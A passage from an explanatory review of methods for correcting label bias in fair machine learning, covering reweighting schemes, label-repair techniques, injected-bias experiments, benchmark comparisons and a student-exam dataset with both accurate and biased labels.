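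### When errors depend on individual features

Most of these corrections assume that everyone in a group with the same true label has the same chance of a flip. Suppose instead that the managers usually recognize strong applicants from Group B but reject most of the other qualified ones. The average flip rate is still 50%:

| | Qualified | Positive and negative labels | Corrected positives and negatives |
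|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 36 of 40 | 26 and 14 | 52 and −12 |
| Average | 18 of 30 | 3 and 27 | 6 and 24 |
| Weak | 6 of 30 | 1 and 29 | 2 and 28 |
| Total | 60 of 100 | 30 and 70 | 60 and 40 |

The corrected loss gives the right total, but the classifier rejects the average applicants, 60% of whom are qualified. An employer who checked only the group's base rate would not notice this error. Liu and Tao's weights fail too, because their formula also uses a single flip rate.

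Confident learning can miss such errors. If the managers rejected every Group B applicant from a particular college, a model trained on their decisions would predict rejection for those applicants. Its predictions would match the labels, so the method would not flag any of those labels. Estimating each group's cutoffs separately would not help, because the errors follow a pattern within Group B.

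A large enough checked sample can reveal these errors. But if the panel's 100 reviews are split evenly among ten kinds of applicant, the margin of error for each kind is about 30 percentage points.

### Repairing labels with a graph

*GFLC* changes suspicious labels instead of removing or reweighting the examples. It connects each example to the ten most similar ones and calculates a score from three parts:

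- disagreement with the labels of similar examples, which makes up 60% of the score
- the model's uncertainty about the example, which makes up 20%
- the improvement in demographic parity from changing the label, which makes up the other 20%.

Before scoring, the method strengthens connections within dense clusters and weakens those between clusters. It then changes the highest-scoring labels until each group's positive rate is within 5% of the overall rate. Unlike confident learning, it prioritizes labels the model is uncertain about.

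The researchers tested the method on a dataset of one million bank account applications, about 1.15% of them fraudulent. They introduced errors into the labels of applicants aged 50 or older. AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random fraudulent application above a random legitimate one, was higher than with an earlier label-correction method, Fair-OBNC:

| Share of labels flipped in the older group | GFLC | Fair-OBNC |
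|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

GFLC also kept the two groups' rates of positive predictions almost equal at every cutoff tested.

The test suited GFLC unusually well. Before introducing errors, the researchers randomly shuffled applicants' age groups. This made the groups' true base rates equal, as the method assumes, and removed any connection between age and the other features. The errors depended only on group and label, so the test does not show whether GFLC can repair errors that depend on applicants' other features. The researchers also compared GFLC with only one other method, and they averaged that method's results over 50 random settings.

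### Detecting biased outlines in images

In image segmentation, a model learns from outlines that people draw around objects such as skin lesions. Each pixel has a label, so an outline that is too small gives many pixels along its edge the wrong label. Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to estimate how common these errors are in each group and whether the outlines tend to be too large or too small.

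They tested it on 30,000 face images by shrinking some of the outlines for women and leaving those for men unchanged. The estimated error rate for women rose from 3.1% to 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were too small, and to 15.0% when half were. The estimate for men stayed near 3%. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

When all of the women's outlines were too small, the signal weakened because the model had itself learned to draw small outlines. The method also missed a subtler change in images of cells. Before the researchers added any bias to a set of skin images, the method estimated error rates of 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. They caution that such a difference may reflect harder images or model errors as well as biased labels.

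To correct the bias, Parikh and colleagues trained a model to learn each group's outlining style, then had it apply the style of a more reliable reference group to everyone. They measured overlap with the true outlines as the shared area divided by the combined area. When half of the women's outlines were too small, the correction raised average overlap from 93.1% to 96.8% and cut the gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.5 points. When all of them were too small, the gap fell from 21.0 to 8.9 points. Fairness constraints and standard methods for random label noise did little to close the gap in face images.

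Like Blum and Stangl's method, this correction requires a group with reliable labels. When half of the outlines were too small and the model chose the reference group, the gap fell only to 4.2 points. The approach makes sense for faces because the correct way to outline a face does not depend on the person's sex. In hiring, it would mean judging Group B by Group A's rule, which is appropriate only if the same features indicate the same qualifications in both groups.

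### Weights based on difficulty

*LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) weights examples by how difficult they are for the model, without using group membership. Let s be the predicted probability of the recorded label and m the highest predicted probability of any label. An example is easy if s equals m and both are high, and hard if m is high but s is much lower. The remaining examples are moderate.

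The weight is the sum of three terms, one mainly for easy examples, one for hard examples and one for moderate examples. Three adjustable numbers, shared by the whole dataset, control the terms. After each training step, the method updates these numbers to reduce the weighted loss on a small batch of validation data, whose labels may also contain errors. This requires only one extra pass through the model per training step.

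Moturu and colleagues report higher accuracy across many image datasets, especially with high levels of label noise, and improved fairness on census data. However, the method has no direct way to correct a bias against one group. Among the strong applicants in Group B, 22 of 40 have negative labels, so the positive labels need extra weight to outweigh the negative ones. But the method gives positive and negative labels the same weight when the model predicts a probability of one half. Validation labels from the same managers would also provide no evidence that those managers were too harsh.

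### Buying more labels

An employer that buys more labels from the same source can make its model less fair. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, whose experiment with tweets was described earlier, also tested this on census data. The researchers simulated true labels by changing women's negative labels to positive until women and men had equal base rates. They trained a classifier on the original labels, starting with ten and adding up to 200 more, one at a time.

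They compared five ways to choose the next example. One picked examples at random, and another picked the ones the model was most uncertain about. The other three also tried to improve fairness, for example by favoring the group with lower measured performance.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* found that, with one of these fairness-focused strategies, the gap in true positive rates between men and women seemed to shrink at first when measured on the original labels, but grew on the simulated true labels as the classifier received more data. The other four strategies showed a similar pattern. The original labels were also misleading for choosing a strategy. Selecting the most uncertain examples produced the smallest accuracy gap of the five strategies on the original labels, but the largest on the simulated true labels.

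The researchers call for selection methods that account for label bias, and they advise developers to investigate how people produced the labels before choosing a method. They do not conclude that collecting data is futile, but they did not test a remedy. The employer would probably do better to spend the money on having an independent panel review some of the rejected Group B applicants than on collecting more verdicts from the same managers.

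## Experiments that inject known label bias

Researchers can test a correction for label bias by creating the bias themselves. They take a dataset, treat its labels as correct and flip some of the labels used for training. They then measure the trained classifier's accuracy on unchanged test labels. A perfect correction would make the classifier as accurate as one trained on the original labels.

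The original labels may not be the right standard. In US census data, which many of these experiments use, 31% of men and 11% of women have a positive label, meaning an income above $50,000. If errors are measured against these labels, weights that equalize the groups' base rates cause measured errors even before anyone flips a label. Researchers who simulate their data avoid this problem because they generate the true labels themselves.

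The injected bias is also simpler than most real bias. Researchers usually flip the labels of truly positive members of Group B with equal probability, as in Blum and Stangl's model. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such a procedure cannot recreate real-world bias. A method that passes the test may still fail when managers' errors depend on a résumé's contents.

### How much damage flipped labels do

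Ceccon and colleagues measured the harm from label bias without any correction. They used seven datasets, with two definitions of the disadvantaged group for the census data, which gave eight comparisons. In each, they flipped 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and trained ten models. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates on the original test labels, in percentage points. The models are neural networks for the two image datasets and logistic regressions for the others.

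The second column gives the AUC of a model that predicts a person's group from the features, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data and disadvantaged group | AUC for group | No flips | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| Census income, unmarried people | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 |
| Crime rates of communities, by race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 |
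| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| Skin images, darker skin | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Defendants, Black people | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, non-White people | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Flipping 20% of the positives caused a statistically significant increase in the gap in four of the eight comparisons. When all positives were flipped, the gap was largest in the four cases where the features predicted the group almost perfectly. In the last two rows, where the features predicted the group less well, the flips lowered both groups' true positive rates, the pattern described earlier.

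Most of the harm can be invisible in an overall score. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped 80% of women's positive labels in the census data, the true positive rate for women fell from 53% to 7%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates for everyone, fell only from 77% to 73%.

A fairness score can be even more misleading. In the data on defendants, a support vector classifier, another standard type of model, had a gap of 18 points when no labels were flipped. When every positive label for Black defendants was flipped, the gap disappeared because the classifier gave everyone a negative prediction.

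### When leaving the group out works better

Flips in women's labels cannot affect a classifier trained only on men. In the census data, logistic regression trained this way had a true positive rate of 41% for women. Including women with correct labels raised this to 53%. With 20% of the women's positive labels flipped, the rate was 40%, and with 80% flipped, it was 7%. For this dataset, including women therefore stopped improving their true positive rate at a flip rate of about 20%.

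The earlier comparisons at a 20% flip rate were mostly too noisy to show a benefit from omission. One of the clearer cases was the census data split by marital status, where leaving out unmarried people reduced the gap by 13 points, with a standard deviation of 6. But omission also reduced that gap by 7 points when no labels were flipped, so the flips account for only part of the benefit.

The advantage of omitting the group is much clearer at a flip rate of 80%. Ceccon and colleagues did not make this comparison themselves, but their separate results allow it. Omitting the group gave a smaller gap in all eight cases, for example 21 points instead of 52 for women in the census data and 6 instead of 40 in the chest X-rays.

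Omission works only if the advantaged group's rule is reasonably good for everyone, an assumption that Blum and Stangl's model does not make. Ceccon and colleagues did not test reweighting, so they do not show whether it would have done better than omission.

### Mislabeled digits

Jiang and Nachum tested their method on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They chose 20% of the training images at random and labeled them all as 2. About a tenth of those were already 2s, so roughly 18% of the labels became wrong, and the share of images labeled 2 rose from about 10% to 28%. They then measured accuracy on correctly labeled test images:

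| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Biased labels, least confident 2s changed to the next most likely digit | 89.79% |
| Biased labels, penalty for predicting too many 2s | 94.05% |
| Biased labels, Jiang–Nachum method | 96.16% |

The method recovered about 83% of the lost accuracy and made about a third fewer errors than the best competing method, even though the injected bias violates the method's assumption. Under that assumption, an image that is certainly not a 2 would never be labeled a 2, but here such images had a 20% chance of getting that label.

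The test is less informative about bias between groups, because it has no demographic groups. The fairness constraint required 10% of the predictions to be 2s, the digit's true share. An employer in the same position would already know what share of applicants is qualified.

Knowing that share would also allow a simpler correction without repeated training: weighting each example labeled 2 by 10/28, or 0.36, and all other examples by 90/72, or 1.25. Jiang and Nachum did not test these weights, so the experiment does not show that adjusting weights over many rounds is better than computing them once. Kamiran and Calders' weights would have had no effect here, because with only one group they all equal 1.

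The bias was also mild in that the correct label remained the majority for every digit, including 7, where about 80% of images kept it. A perfect learner with unlimited data would therefore have needed no correction. The uncorrected network probably lost accuracy because it learned some of the individual wrong labels. The experiment did not reproduce the more serious danger in hiring, which is that most qualified applicants are wrongly rejected.

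### Simple and adjusted weights on the same data

Sharma and colleagues compared Kamiran and Calders' weights directly with the Jiang–Nachum method, along with seven other fairness methods. They used four real datasets and one synthetic one:

| Dataset | Approximate size | Positive or negative outcome | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 45,000 | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| Bank marketing | 41,000 | Customer opens a term deposit | Aged 25 or under, and over 25 |
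| Defendants | 6,000 | Reoffending | Black and White |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Men and women |
| Synthetic | 20,000 | Artificial label | Two artificial groups |

The experiments used 110 versions of each dataset's training data. In 100 versions, between 10% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive examples were kept and, independently, between 10% and 100% of its negative examples. In the other ten, between 0% and 90% of the group's positive labels were flipped. Every experiment was repeated five times with two basic models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. The test data stayed unchanged.

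The main criterion was stability, meaning that a classifier's error rate and unfairness change little as the bias increases. Many fairness methods did badly on this measure. As the bias grew, they often became less accurate and less fair than plain logistic regression trained on the original data. Plain logistic regression trained on the biased data was reasonably stable and often fairer than methods designed for fairness.

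Kamiran and Calders' weights, the Jiang–Nachum method and exponentiated gradient all stayed stable under both flipped labels and missing data. Exponentiated gradient trains a series of classifiers on reweighted data and chooses among them at random when it makes predictions. A version without the random choice was very unstable, so Sharma and colleagues suggested that randomness might help when data are biased.

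The Jiang–Nachum method and exponentiated gradient were as stable as Kamiran and Calders' weights and had smaller gaps in error rates. The two reweighting methods, Jiang–Nachum and Kamiran–Calders, were often among the three methods with the lowest average error. Kamiran and Calders' weights are designed to equalize the rates of positive predictions, and they were often among the best at doing so.

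However, the Jiang–Nachum method's advantage in fairness comes from the 100 versions with missing data. Sharma and colleagues' averages leave out the ten versions with flipped labels, which they show only in plots of individual results. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that both methods tolerate flips better than many alternatives, but weak evidence about which corrects label bias better.

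The choice of fairness criterion also complicates the comparison. Sharma and colleagues ran the Jiang–Nachum method with equalized odds, which fails under random wrongful rejections in Blum and Stangl's analysis. The method might have done better or worse with demographic parity or equal opportunity, depending on whether the dataset originally satisfied that criterion.

### A proof that covers only missing data

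Sharma and colleagues also prove a guarantee for Kamiran and Calders' weights. Suppose that some of the disadvantaged group's positives, or some of its negatives, are missing from the training data. Let α be the share of the smallest combination of group and label in the original data, divided by the share of the largest. With enough training data, the error of the reweighted classifier is then very likely to be at most

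(16/α³) × (error of the best classifier),

plus a term that shrinks toward zero as the data grow.

The guarantee holds however many examples are missing, as long as some remain, but the bound is very loose. Even when all four combinations are equally common, which makes α equal to 1, the bound is 16 times the lowest possible error. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the bound is 160%, which rules out nothing. In the census data, high-earning women are about 3.6% of the people and lower-earning men about 46.8%. That makes α about 0.08 and the multiplier about 34,000.

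The proof does not apply to flipped labels, because flipping moves qualified people into the negative class and changes the mix of people in it. The only evidence that the method is stable under flips therefore comes from the experiments.

### Simulations in which reweighting failed

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan criticize researchers who acknowledge label bias when designing fair models but ignore it when evaluating them. According to Favier and colleagues, Wick's team generated data in which the groups had equal base rates and people with the same features had the same chance of a positive label. The team then added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias and tested the models on both biased and unbiased data.

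The models included one trained with Kamiran and Calders' weights and two trained with a penalty for unequal rates of positive predictions. One penalty used the biased training data, and the other used a separate unbiased sample without labels. Wick and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct. On unbiased data, fairer models tended to have higher scores, which contradicts the common view that making a model fairer reduces its accuracy.

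Favier and colleagues conclude that, as their theory predicts, Kamiran and Calders' weights failed to correct label bias. The penalties worked under label bias, where equal prediction rates remain the right target. When people were missing from the data, only the penalty based on the unbiased sample worked.

Favier and colleagues are less clear about how the weights perform under selection bias. They include the weights among the methods that overcorrect when people are missing from the data, but elsewhere conclude that the weights specifically address missing data. Their finding that the weights fail under label bias is more secure because they describe it consistently.

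Favier and colleagues then ran their own simulations. They drew each person's group and label independently, so the groups had equal base rates, and generated the features from both. They added bias to the training data, compared several methods on fair data, and averaged the results over ten runs. Their basic model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

Kamiran and Calders' weights again failed to correct label bias. Adversarial debiasing, which resembles the adversarial training described earlier for hate speech classifiers, worked best for label bias but did less well when people were missing from the data. The weights also performed worse than expected when people were missing, although they should be able to correct that problem. A method that adjusts each feature separately performed better than most, but Favier and colleagues suspect that their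 way of generating the features happened to suit it.

Neither set of simulations included the Jiang–Nachum method. When its criterion is demographic parity, the method is more like the penalties than like fixed weights, because both respond to the classifier's predictions. The success of the penalties under label bias therefore gives the method only indirect support.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. A method is stable if its results barely change as the bias grows, even if they are mediocre throughout. Favier and colleagues tested whether a method recovers the fair model rather than whether it is stable.

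An example shows how much the definition of success can matter. Suppose each group has the same mix of 100 applicants as before: 40 strong, 30 average and 30 weak, whose probabilities of being qualified are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The managers wrongly reject some of Group B's qualified applicants at random. The table shows the expected number of wrong decisions among all 200 applicants for a flexible classifier trained on unlimited data, with each applicant's group as an input. These are illustrative calculations, not published results.

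| Flip rate in Group B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 44 | 50 | 82 | 82 |
| Kamiran and Calders | 44 | 44 | 56 | 88 |
| Jiang–Nachum, both groups listed | 44 | 44 | 56 | 88 |
| Blum and Stangl | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Jiang–Nachum, only Group B listed | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

Even the best classifier makes 44 errors. A classifier trained with Kamiran and Calders' weights matches it at a flip rate of 0.2. At 0.5, the weighted classifier selects 40 people from each group, so it would pass a test of fairness, but it wrongly rejects the average applicants in both groups. At 0.8, it also rejects everyone in Group B and does worse than a classifier trained without weights.

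In this example, the result depends on whether the employer leaves Group A's correct labels alone, not on whether it computes the weights from counts or adjusts them over repeated training. An experiment that tested only Kamiran and Calders' weights could therefore find that reweighting fails under heavy label bias, even though another set of weights would have succeeded.

The groups' original base rates may explain another part of the conflict. Of every 10,000 women in the census data, about 1,136 have positive labels. Flipping 90% of those labels leaves 114 positives. Kamiran and Calders' formula then gives each remaining positive a weight of about 19, for a total of roughly 2,160. The 1,022 wrongly labeled women have a total weight of about 810, so the correct labels still outweigh the wrong ones among women whose features clearly indicate a high income.

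The weights are this large partly because they are also meant to remove the original gap between men and women, which the test treats as real. That extra correction helps offset the injected flips. The weights are smaller in simulated data with equal base rates, where there is no original gap. In the hiring example at a flip rate of 0.9, the remaining positives in Group B have a total weight of 33 and are outweighed by the wrongly labeled applicants, whose total is about 38.

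This calculation suggests that Sharma and colleagues may have found the weights more robust than they would be if injected flips were the only difference between the groups. But it covers one dataset and an idealized classifier, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing only the original base rates.

The type of model could matter too. Sharma and colleagues used two linear models, which have limited ability to fit individual examples, while Favier and colleagues used random forests. Running both kinds of model on both kinds of data would help distinguish this explanation from the others.

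### Random forests and flexible networks

Favier and colleagues suggest that random forests may respond less to weights than other models do, which could explain the poor results on missing data. They do not test this hypothesis, but it is plausible given how random forests work.

By default, many programs keep splitting each tree's training data until every final branch contains only one label, except where people with different labels have identical features. A branch with only negatives predicts a negative whatever the weights are. Weights can still influence where the tree splits, but Elkan's work on decision trees suggests that this effect is often small.

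In the earlier example, 18 of the 40 strong applicants have positive labels and 22 have negative ones. Blum and Stangl's weight of 3.5 should raise the predicted probability for these applicants from 0.45 to 0.74. But if each tree completely separates the positives from the negatives, about 45% of the trees may still vote for a new strong applicant, and the forest would reject the applicant. Limiting the depth of the trees would leave positives and negatives together in the final branches, where the weights could change the result.

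Ceccon and colleagues found that flipping 80% of women's positive labels in the census data lowered a random forest's true positive rate for women from 54% to 6%, about as large a drop as for logistic regression. If the hypothesis that forests are only weakly sensitive to weights is right, a forest can learn the label bias fully and still respond poorly to reweighting.

A similar problem arises when a neural network fits every training label. Its loss on each example is then almost zero, so the weighted sum of the losses is also almost zero, whatever positive weights the employer chose. The network reproduces the wrong rejections along with the correct labels. The weights can still affect how the network trains and what it predicts for new people.

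The MNIST experiment shows that reweighting can make a large difference to the accuracy of a big network that has not trained for long. Jiang and Nachum used a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, or nearly three million parameters, and 60,000 training images. They trained it for 10,000 steps of 50 images, about eight passes through the data, and reweighting raised accuracy by eight percentage points. They did not report how many of the wrong training labels the network had learned by then, so the result may not extend to networks trained until they fit every label.

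An employer can check for this problem by comparing a trained model's predictions on its training examples with the recorded labels. If they almost always match, even where strong Group B applicants were rejected, the weights have probably had little effect. Stopping training earlier or using a simpler model would give the weights more influence.

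## Tests on real data whose labels may be biased

Researchers who add bias to a dataset's labels can test a correction against the original labels. An employer with real records usually has only its managers' judgments, both for training a classifier and for testing it. If those judgments are biased, a successful correction can lower measured accuracy and worsen some measures of fairness.

### How biased test labels mislead

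Suppose the employer tests two classifiers on 100 applicants, 50 from each group, and 30 in each group are qualified. The managers judged Group A correctly but rejected 15 of Group B's qualified applicants, all from a college they disliked. One classifier has learned to copy the managers' decisions, including their bias against that college. The other makes the right decision for everyone.

| | Copies the managers | Always right |
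|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy on true labels | 85% | 100% |
| Gap in selection rates | 30 points | 0 points |
| Equalized odds gap on recorded labels | 0 points | 43 points |
| Equalized odds gap on true labels | 50 points | 0 points |

The equalized odds gap here is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. The classifier that is always right appears to have a false positive rate of 43% in Group B, because 15 of the group's 35 recorded negatives are in fact qualified, and it accepts them. An employer who relied on the recorded labels would choose the classifier that copies the managers, on both accuracy and equalized odds. The better classifier comes out ahead only on selection rates, which do not depend on labels.

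Favier and colleagues call the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false, because researchers measure both on data they assume to be biased. But a measured loss of accuracy can also be real. If the managers had been right about the 15 applicants, the second classifier would have made 15 mistakes, and its results on the recorded labels would have been the same.

Legast, Calders and Fouss measured these distortions in *No evaluation without fair representation* (2026). They used student records in which men and women had similar pass rates, and treated the recorded results as correct. To create biased labels, they lowered one group's scores before applying the pass mark. They then scored each classifier on both the original and the biased test labels. The biased labels distorted accuracy and equalized odds but not demographic parity.

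Removing people from the test data distorted every measure, including demographic parity. In one experiment, the researchers removed some of the disadvantaged group's positives and some of the other group's negatives. Kamiran and Calders' weights made the classifier fairer and more accurate on the complete test data, but on the biased test data the same weights seemed to reduce accuracy without improving demographic parity.

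### Jiang and Nachum's benchmark results

Jiang and Nachum tested their method on five standard datasets, using the recorded labels for both training and testing. They compared it with ordinary logistic regression, with a separate cutoff for each group, and with a penalty for unfairness during training. Each cell below gives the error rate, followed by the fairness violation in percentage points:

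| Criterion and dataset | No correction | Separate cutoffs | Penalty in training | Jiang–Nachum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, census income | 14.15%, 11.7 | 16.60%, 1.3 | 20.47%, 2.0 | 16.51%, 0.4 |
| Demographic parity, defendants | 31.49%, 20.5 | 32.53%, 2.0 | 40.16%, 5.0 | 35.44%, 1.6 |
| Demographic parity, communities | 11.62%, 42.1 | 32.06%, 6.5 | 28.46%, 5.2 | 30.06%, 1.1 |
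| Demographic parity, bank marketing | 9.41%, 3.5 | 9.70%, 0.7 | 10.46%, 1.3 | 9.63%, 0.6 |
| Demographic parity, German credit | 24.85%, 7.7 | 24.85%, 3.5 | 25.45%, 4.1 | 25.15%, 1.4 |
| Equal opportunity, census income | 14.15%, 12.0 | 14.43%, 1.7 | 19.67%, 3.7 | 14.46%, 0.9 |
| Equal opportunity, defendants | 31.49%, 23.7 | 31.63%, 2.6 | 36.92%, 11.4 | 33.63%, 7.7 |
| Equal opportunity, communities | 11.62%, 55.1 | 17.64%, 5.8 | 28.45%, 9.0 | 26.85%, 8.3 |
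| Equal opportunity, bank marketing | 9.41%, 14.5 | 9.55%, 5.1 | 9.86%, 12.4 | 9.48%, 4.3 |
| Equal opportunity, German credit | 24.85%, 11.2 | 24.54%, 9.2 | 27.27%, 7.6 | 25.45%, 6.6 |

The Jiang–Nachum method left the smallest violation of demographic parity on all five datasets. It did less well on equal opportunity, where separate cutoffs left a smaller violation and made fewer errors on the defendant and community data.

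Jiang and Nachum made ten more comparisons, using either equalized odds or demographic parity with a classifier that is not given protected group membership. Their method left the smallest violation in seven. In the other three, the penalty left a smaller violation but caused more errors.

The benchmark omits Kamiran and Calders' weights, so it cannot show whether repeated training improves on weights computed from counts. The version that Jiang and Nachum published in 2020 cites those weights as a similar strategy but reports the same benchmark results. It revises the method's accuracy on the mislabeled digits from 96.16% to 97.00%.

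Correcting for label bias can appear to reduce accuracy substantially, as it did on the community data. A positive label in these data means that a community's crime rate is above the 70th percentile, so about 30% of the labels are positive. A classifier that predicted a low crime rate for every community would therefore have an error rate of about 30%, and it would satisfy demographic parity perfectly. Measured against the recorded labels, the Jiang–Nachum classifier was no more accurate than this constant classifier, with an error rate of 30.06%.

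Elsewhere the loss of accuracy was small enough that a few wrong labels could explain it. On the defendant data, the correction for demographic parity raised the error rate by 3.95 percentage points. When two classifiers disagree about a person, exactly one of them is right. If the recorded label is wrong, correcting it removes an error from one classifier and adds one to the other, which changes the difference between their error counts by two.

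At least about 2% of the labels, half of 3.95%, would have to be wrong for the corrected classifier to match the uncorrected one's accuracy. For the census data, the minimum is about 1.2%. These minimums assume that every wrong label belongs to someone whom only the corrected classifier classified correctly. Other wrong labels would leave the accuracy gap unchanged or widen it.

### What the benchmark labels record

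Whether such errors are plausible depends on where the labels came from. Income, re-arrest and subscription to a bank product are not judgments by human labelers. In the census data, often called Adult, a woman who earns $40,000, below the $50,000 cutoff, has a correct negative label even if discrimination has held down her pay. A prediction that she earns more than $50,000 might be right in a fairer labor market, but it is wrong about her actual income.

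*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) states that newer US census datasets contain no label bias, though they may contain other kinds of bias. If Adult also has no label bias, the rise in error from 14.15% to 16.51% is a real loss of accuracy in predicting income.

Label bias is more plausible in the defendant data, often called COMPAS after the risk tool, because re-arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. The rise in error from 31.49% to 35.44% could therefore include some correct predictions about people who reoffended without being arrested, or who seemed riskier because the police watched them more closely. Researchers cannot tell from the arrest records how many such predictions there are.

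Despite these problems, comparative studies still mostly reuse standard benchmarks such as COMPAS, Adult and German credit (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). Good results on these benchmarks show that a method can satisfy a fairness criterion on real data, but they are much weaker evidence that the method corrects biased human judgments.

### How few wrong labels can change a fairness assessment

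Fogliato and colleagues also examined how many missed reoffenders it would take to change conclusions about risk scores, again assuming that arrest records missed only white reoffenders.

One of their tests concerned calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. COMPAS, which gives scores from 1 to 10, passed a statistical test of calibration when the researchers used arrests as the labels. It would have failed if the arrest data had missed as few as 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of 8. When the researchers limited the missed reoffenders at each score to a tenth of the recorded ones, 30 were enough to make it fail.

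The share of white defendants who must have reoffended without an arrest for COMPAS to fail depends on the test. With a regression that assumes the same racial difference at every score, COMPAS could fail if the share were 4%. At 7%, it would fail whatever scores those defendants had.

Undetected reoffending can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. Of 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a recorded new offense. If another 1,001 (about 7% of all white reoffenders) had reoffended undetected, the score could have been well calibrated. One passage in the paper says the score underestimates white offenders' risk, but that must be a slip, because counting undetected reoffenders would then make the error larger.

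Undetected reoffending also makes accuracy uncertain. The measured AUC of COMPAS for white defendants was about 0.69. If 5% of them had reoffended undetected, the true AUC could be between 0.63 and 0.76. If 12% had, it could be between 0.51 and 0.84.

These results describe extreme cases, in which the missed reoffenders have whatever scores would change the conclusion most. Fogliato and colleagues do not estimate how many reoffenders the police actually missed. Their approach is useful because it replaces the assumption that the labels are correct with a number people can debate. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes their work as one of the earliest such analyses in fair machine learning and develops a broader framework that also covers selection bias. An employer could use the same approach to report how many of the managers' verdicts would have to be wrong for a reweighted classifier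 to be more accurate.

### A dataset with both accurate and biased labels

A more direct test requires two labels for each person. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presented such a dataset, and *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes it in detail. The dataset is built from records of high school students who had taken an exam. The accurate label is whether a student passed, because every student had a chance to show their ability.

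To obtain biased labels, the researchers asked each participant to rank eight students and predict their grades from short profiles, without seeing their exams. The profiles contained facts such as study time and alcohol consumption, and a first name that indicated the student's sex. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school, such as the profiles of two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one.

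A smaller preliminary experiment tested whether sex itself affected the predictions. Participants saw the same profiles with the student's sex switched, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on résumés. They predicted lower grades for some profiles when the student was male.

Lenders turned the rankings into labels by marking the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as failing and the two highest as passing. The other four kept their actual results. The biased labels differ from the exam results as follows:

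| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 of 428 = 84% | 346 of 428 = 81% |
| Labeled as passing | 324 of 428 = 76% | 248 of 428 = 58% |
| Passed but labeled as failing | 54 of 361 = 15% | 105 of 346 = 30% |
| Failed but labeled as passing | 17 of 67 = 25% | 7 of 82 = 9% |

The flip rate was twice as high for boys as for girls, but the errors do not fit Blum and Stangl's model because the participants made both kinds of error about both sexes.

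The errors also depended on the students' study habits. Of the 272 students who studied for less than two hours, 94 (35%) passed the exam but received a failing label, compared with 11% of the other students. Among those who studied little, the rates for boys and girls were similar, at 36% and 32%, but two thirds of these students were boys. Part of the bias against boys therefore came from assumptions about studying little, a habit more common among boys. A single weight for all boys with passing labels cannot exactly correct this pattern.

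Lenders trained classifiers on the biased labels and tested four corrections: massaging (Kamiran and Calders' relabeling method), exponentiated gradient, situation testing and meta-fair learning. Situation testing finds people whose labels differ from those of similar people in the other group and corrects their labels. Meta-fair learning maximizes accuracy under a fairness constraint.

Massaging and exponentiated gradient seemed to work well when evaluated on the biased labels. When evaluated on the exam results, they narrowed the gap between boys' and girls' predicted pass rates but were less accurate than a model with no correction. They predicted passes for more boys, but often for boys who had not passed. Situation testing did better, especially with logistic regression. Meta-fair learning had acceptable accuracy but left a relatively large gap.

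Lenders did not test Kamiran and Calders' weights or Jiang and Nachum's method. Of the four methods tested, exponentiated gradient is the closest to reweighting, but its poor result is only indirect evidence about reweighting because, as Jiang and Nachum point out, methods of this type can in effect train on changed labels as well as changed weights.

The dataset is also limited because it covers only 856 students and the participants were not teachers making real decisions. Some of their errors reflect a lack of information rather than prejudice, since nobody can reliably predict an exam result from a few facts. Exam results are also an imperfect standard if some students had more help preparing. Still, the dataset is a useful complement to experiments with injected bias because its errors came from people's judgments rather than a formula.

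### Rankings that change with the test labels

Defrance and colleagues tested ten fairness methods on the same students, training neural networks on the biased labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured on those labels but more accurate when measured on the exam results. The methods that offered the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the exam results. The ten methods included exponentiated gradient and a form of resampling, but again not Kamiran and Calders' weights or the Jiang–Nachum method.

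Lenders found that two corrections reduced accuracy on the exam results, while Defrance and colleagues found that fairness and accuracy generally rose together. The two studies used different models and mostly different methods, and the dataset is too small to show which pattern is more typical. In both studies, biased test labels were a poor guide to which correction worked best.

Legast and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments with lowered scores. The two methods that performed best on the fair labels looked poor on the biased ones. Both change predictions the classifier is unsure about, in favor of the disadvantaged group. Massaging looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair ones, as it had in Lenders's test. The design may have favored the two best methods, because lowering everyone's score mostly affects people who would otherwise have passed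 narrowly.

### Evidence from systems in use

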